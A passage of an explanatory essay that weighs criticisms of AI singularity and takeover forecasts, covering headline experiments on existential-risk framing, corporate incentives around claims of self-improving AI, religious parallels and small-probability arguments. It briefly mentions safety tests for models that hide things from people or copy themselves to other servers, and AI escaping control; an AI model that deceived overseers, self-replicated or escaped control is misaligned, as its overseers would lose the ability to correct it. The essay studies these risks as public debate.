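Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. One group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

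The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed these ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people, US) | May 2024 (3,000 people, US and UK) | June 2024 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
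| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative, but only one of the six is. It shows a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The result still deserves some weight, because the correction guards against chance findings but also makes a real effect easier to miss. But the larger experiment in June did not replicate it, and the two results average a fall of only about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. In June, participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

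These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or job losses. They can't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also call both kinds of risk serious, whereas a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them. The experiments therefore leave open whether talk of a takeover diverts money and lawmakers' time.

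In a later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI more than stories of extinction do. Several of the researchers work for campaign groups, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed. If their conclusion is right, campaigns that focus on extinction may win less support for rules that would reduce both kinds of risk.

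The public does not always worry most about the harms that critics emphasise. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), 330 people, chosen to represent the US population, described their fears about AI. They mentioned job losses 144 times, misinformation 55, uncontrollable AI 49, bias 26 and loss of privacy 17. The survey does not show whether bias and privacy ranked lower because of stories about uncontrollable AI.

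Designers also have limited time, but some of their work addresses both present harms and the risk of losing control of AI. Planting faults to test the payroll system described earlier would protect workers' wages now and help to reveal whether later models hide things from people. Other tests address only one of these concerns. Checking whether a model can copy itself to another server does not help someone who was denied a loan by biased software. Swoboda and colleagues give a similar example, in which removing prejudice from training data may do little to prevent an AI from escaping control. A team that has 100 hours for testing and knows both risks are real still has to decide how to divide the time.

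### Who makes the decisions

Davis (2021) argues in *Whose Singularity?* that optimists and pessimists about AI make the same mistake. Both treat the technology as evolving by itself, although people always develop it for economic, political or personal purposes. Davis thinks the singularity story hides two of these purposes. One is rich executives' wish to live forever. The other is what he calls corporate sovereignty, in which corporations become the highest authority over social life and governments can no longer hold them to account. He also complains that Kurzweil and technology executives do not say who will be allowed to merge with machines.

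Davis offers little evidence about executives' motives, mostly their investments in extending life, such as Calico, which Google's investment arm helped to found in 2013 with the aim of "solving" death. Companies would have reason to build general AI even if no executive wanted to live longer, because customers will pay for it. But Davis's question about who decides does not depend on their motives.

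In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, to a group of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. This history may help explain why some people want to replace or redesign humanity, but it isn't evidence about whether machines will be able to do AI research.

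Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test whether a translation program is safe because they know what it is for. A system meant to do everything has no definite purpose to test it against, which is a serious difficulty. Engineers can also test for things a system must never do, but this helps only partly, because they can't list every such thing in advance.

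Companies that announce self-improving AI have a commercial interest in the claim, because investors will pay more for a company if they believe its AI will soon improve itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

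An interested claim can still be true, and Bayes' rule shows how much it should persuade us:

odds after a statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if true / chance of the statement if false)

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that AI is greatly speeding up a company's research. If the company would announce a speedup 95% of the time when there was one, and 80% of the time when there wasn't, its announcement raises the probability only to 54%. If an independent auditor would report a speedup 80% of the time when there was one, and 20% of the time when there wasn't, its report raises the probability to 80%. The company's interest in announcing a speedup makes its announcement weak evidence, but doesn't give us a reason to believe there was no speedup.

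METR is closer to the auditor in this example. Salvaggio says that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment, but Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations pay for METR's work. METR had also criticised Anthropic's arguments in May. However, readers have to trust METR more than they would an ordinary auditor because of Anthropic's redactions.

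Commercial interest can also lead a company to understate what its AI is doing, since admitting to rapid self-improvement may alarm regulators and trigger the company's own safety rules. Anthropic's public estimate of its speedup in August was lower than its private one, so anyone who assumed that AI companies exaggerate would have been misled. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, compared METR's report with Anthropic's policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

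The prospectus also helps answer Davis's question about who decides. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve some of the company's riskiest decisions. If Claude takes over Anthropic's research, these people will have allowed it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" as well as cyberattacks, surveillance states and concentrated wealth and power. However, companies have a legal incentive to include such warnings, because listing a risk helps protect them if investors later sue.

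### The resemblance to prophecy

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, called the ideas of Moravec and Kurzweil "Apocalyptic AI", also the title of his 2010 book. As Geraci and Robinson summarise it, believers divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware, and feel trapped by brains that learn slowly and bodies that die. They expect a glorious new world of computation, which people will enter by uploading their minds into machines. The order of events also resembles one Christian tradition, in which Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates a new Jerusalem. In Apocalyptic AI, technology first creates a paradise on Earth and then leaves biological life behind.

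Davis compares AI forecasters to Harold Camping, an American preacher who predicted that the world would end on 21 May 2011 and, when it did not, moved the date to October. Davis says that forecasters have kept postponing human-level AI since the 1940s. This is a fair criticism of the field but not of Kurzweil, who has kept the same dates since 2005 and could be proved wrong in 2029.

A true theory can resemble a religious story. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. In the 1960s astronomers detected radiation left over from the early universe, and most physicists came to accept that the universe had begun in a hot, dense state.

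Every dated prophecy of the end of the world has failed, but whether that makes the singularity less likely depends on how forecasters arrived at it, not on how similar it sounds. Camping took his dates from the Bible, and no measurement could have corrected him before they passed. Kurzweil's formula for the price of computing makes predictions that anyone can compare with actual chips, and they turned out to be hundreds of times too high. That error counts against his forecast whether or not the forecast resembles Revelation.

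Singularity claims resemble religious ones in promising escape from death. Many people will want to believe such a promise, so its popularity is poor evidence that it is true. The religious parallels are also closest for the claims with the weakest evidence, such as uploaded minds and a universe that becomes conscious, whereas a program that writes most of a company's code has no parallel in Revelation.

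### Fiction and small probabilities

The philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) asks in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* whether worry about the singularity is "just a narrative about fictional AI based on human fears". He notes that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume, without examining the idea at length, that intelligence is a single quantity by which any two minds can be ranked. He also thinks it unclear whether actual AI research is heading towards a singularity.

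The second doubt is weaker in 2026 because companies are deliberately automating AI research, but the doubt about intelligence is still important. The AI agents that ran hundreds of experiments with little help were poor at noticing when an idea had failed, so skill at one part of research does not guarantee skill at the rest.

Müller nevertheless thinks the singularity is worth discussing even if it is very unlikely, because sceptics may be wrong and the harm would be enormous. In the same article he also discusses present harms, including manipulation and bias, and calls the surveillance economy a scandal that has not received enough public attention.

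In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) generalizes this reasoning, arguing that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Price suggests that people should demand that a technology that could destroy humanity be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Even a one-in-ten-million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 expected deaths.

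This is a strong argument against dismissing the risk, but how much attention the risk should get also depends on how much good the attention would do. Suppose a research programme could reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth. If the chance was 1%, the programme would save 8.2 million lives on average. If it was one in ten million, the programme would save 82, and the same money might save more people from faulty medical software.

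Critics also worry that such reasoning would let anyone demand anything by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Nolan reports that Amodei's estimate is between 10% and 25%. These are opinions, and the people who answer such surveys may be unusually worried. But a critic who puts the chance at one in ten million has to believe that the median estimate is 500,000 times too high.

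### Truth and emphasis

Of these criticisms, only Müller's doubt about intelligence directly challenges the forecast that machines will take over their own development. Davis's argument mainly challenges the claim that this is inevitable, since executives who choose to automate research could choose otherwise. It may even make the forecast more believable, because people who expect to profit from automation have a reason to continue.

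The complaint about distraction is only about how much attention singularity claims get. People could spend too much time on a takeover even if one were coming, and proving a takeover impossible would not make biased software fairer. The comparison with prophecy is about why people believe the forecast, not whether it is true.
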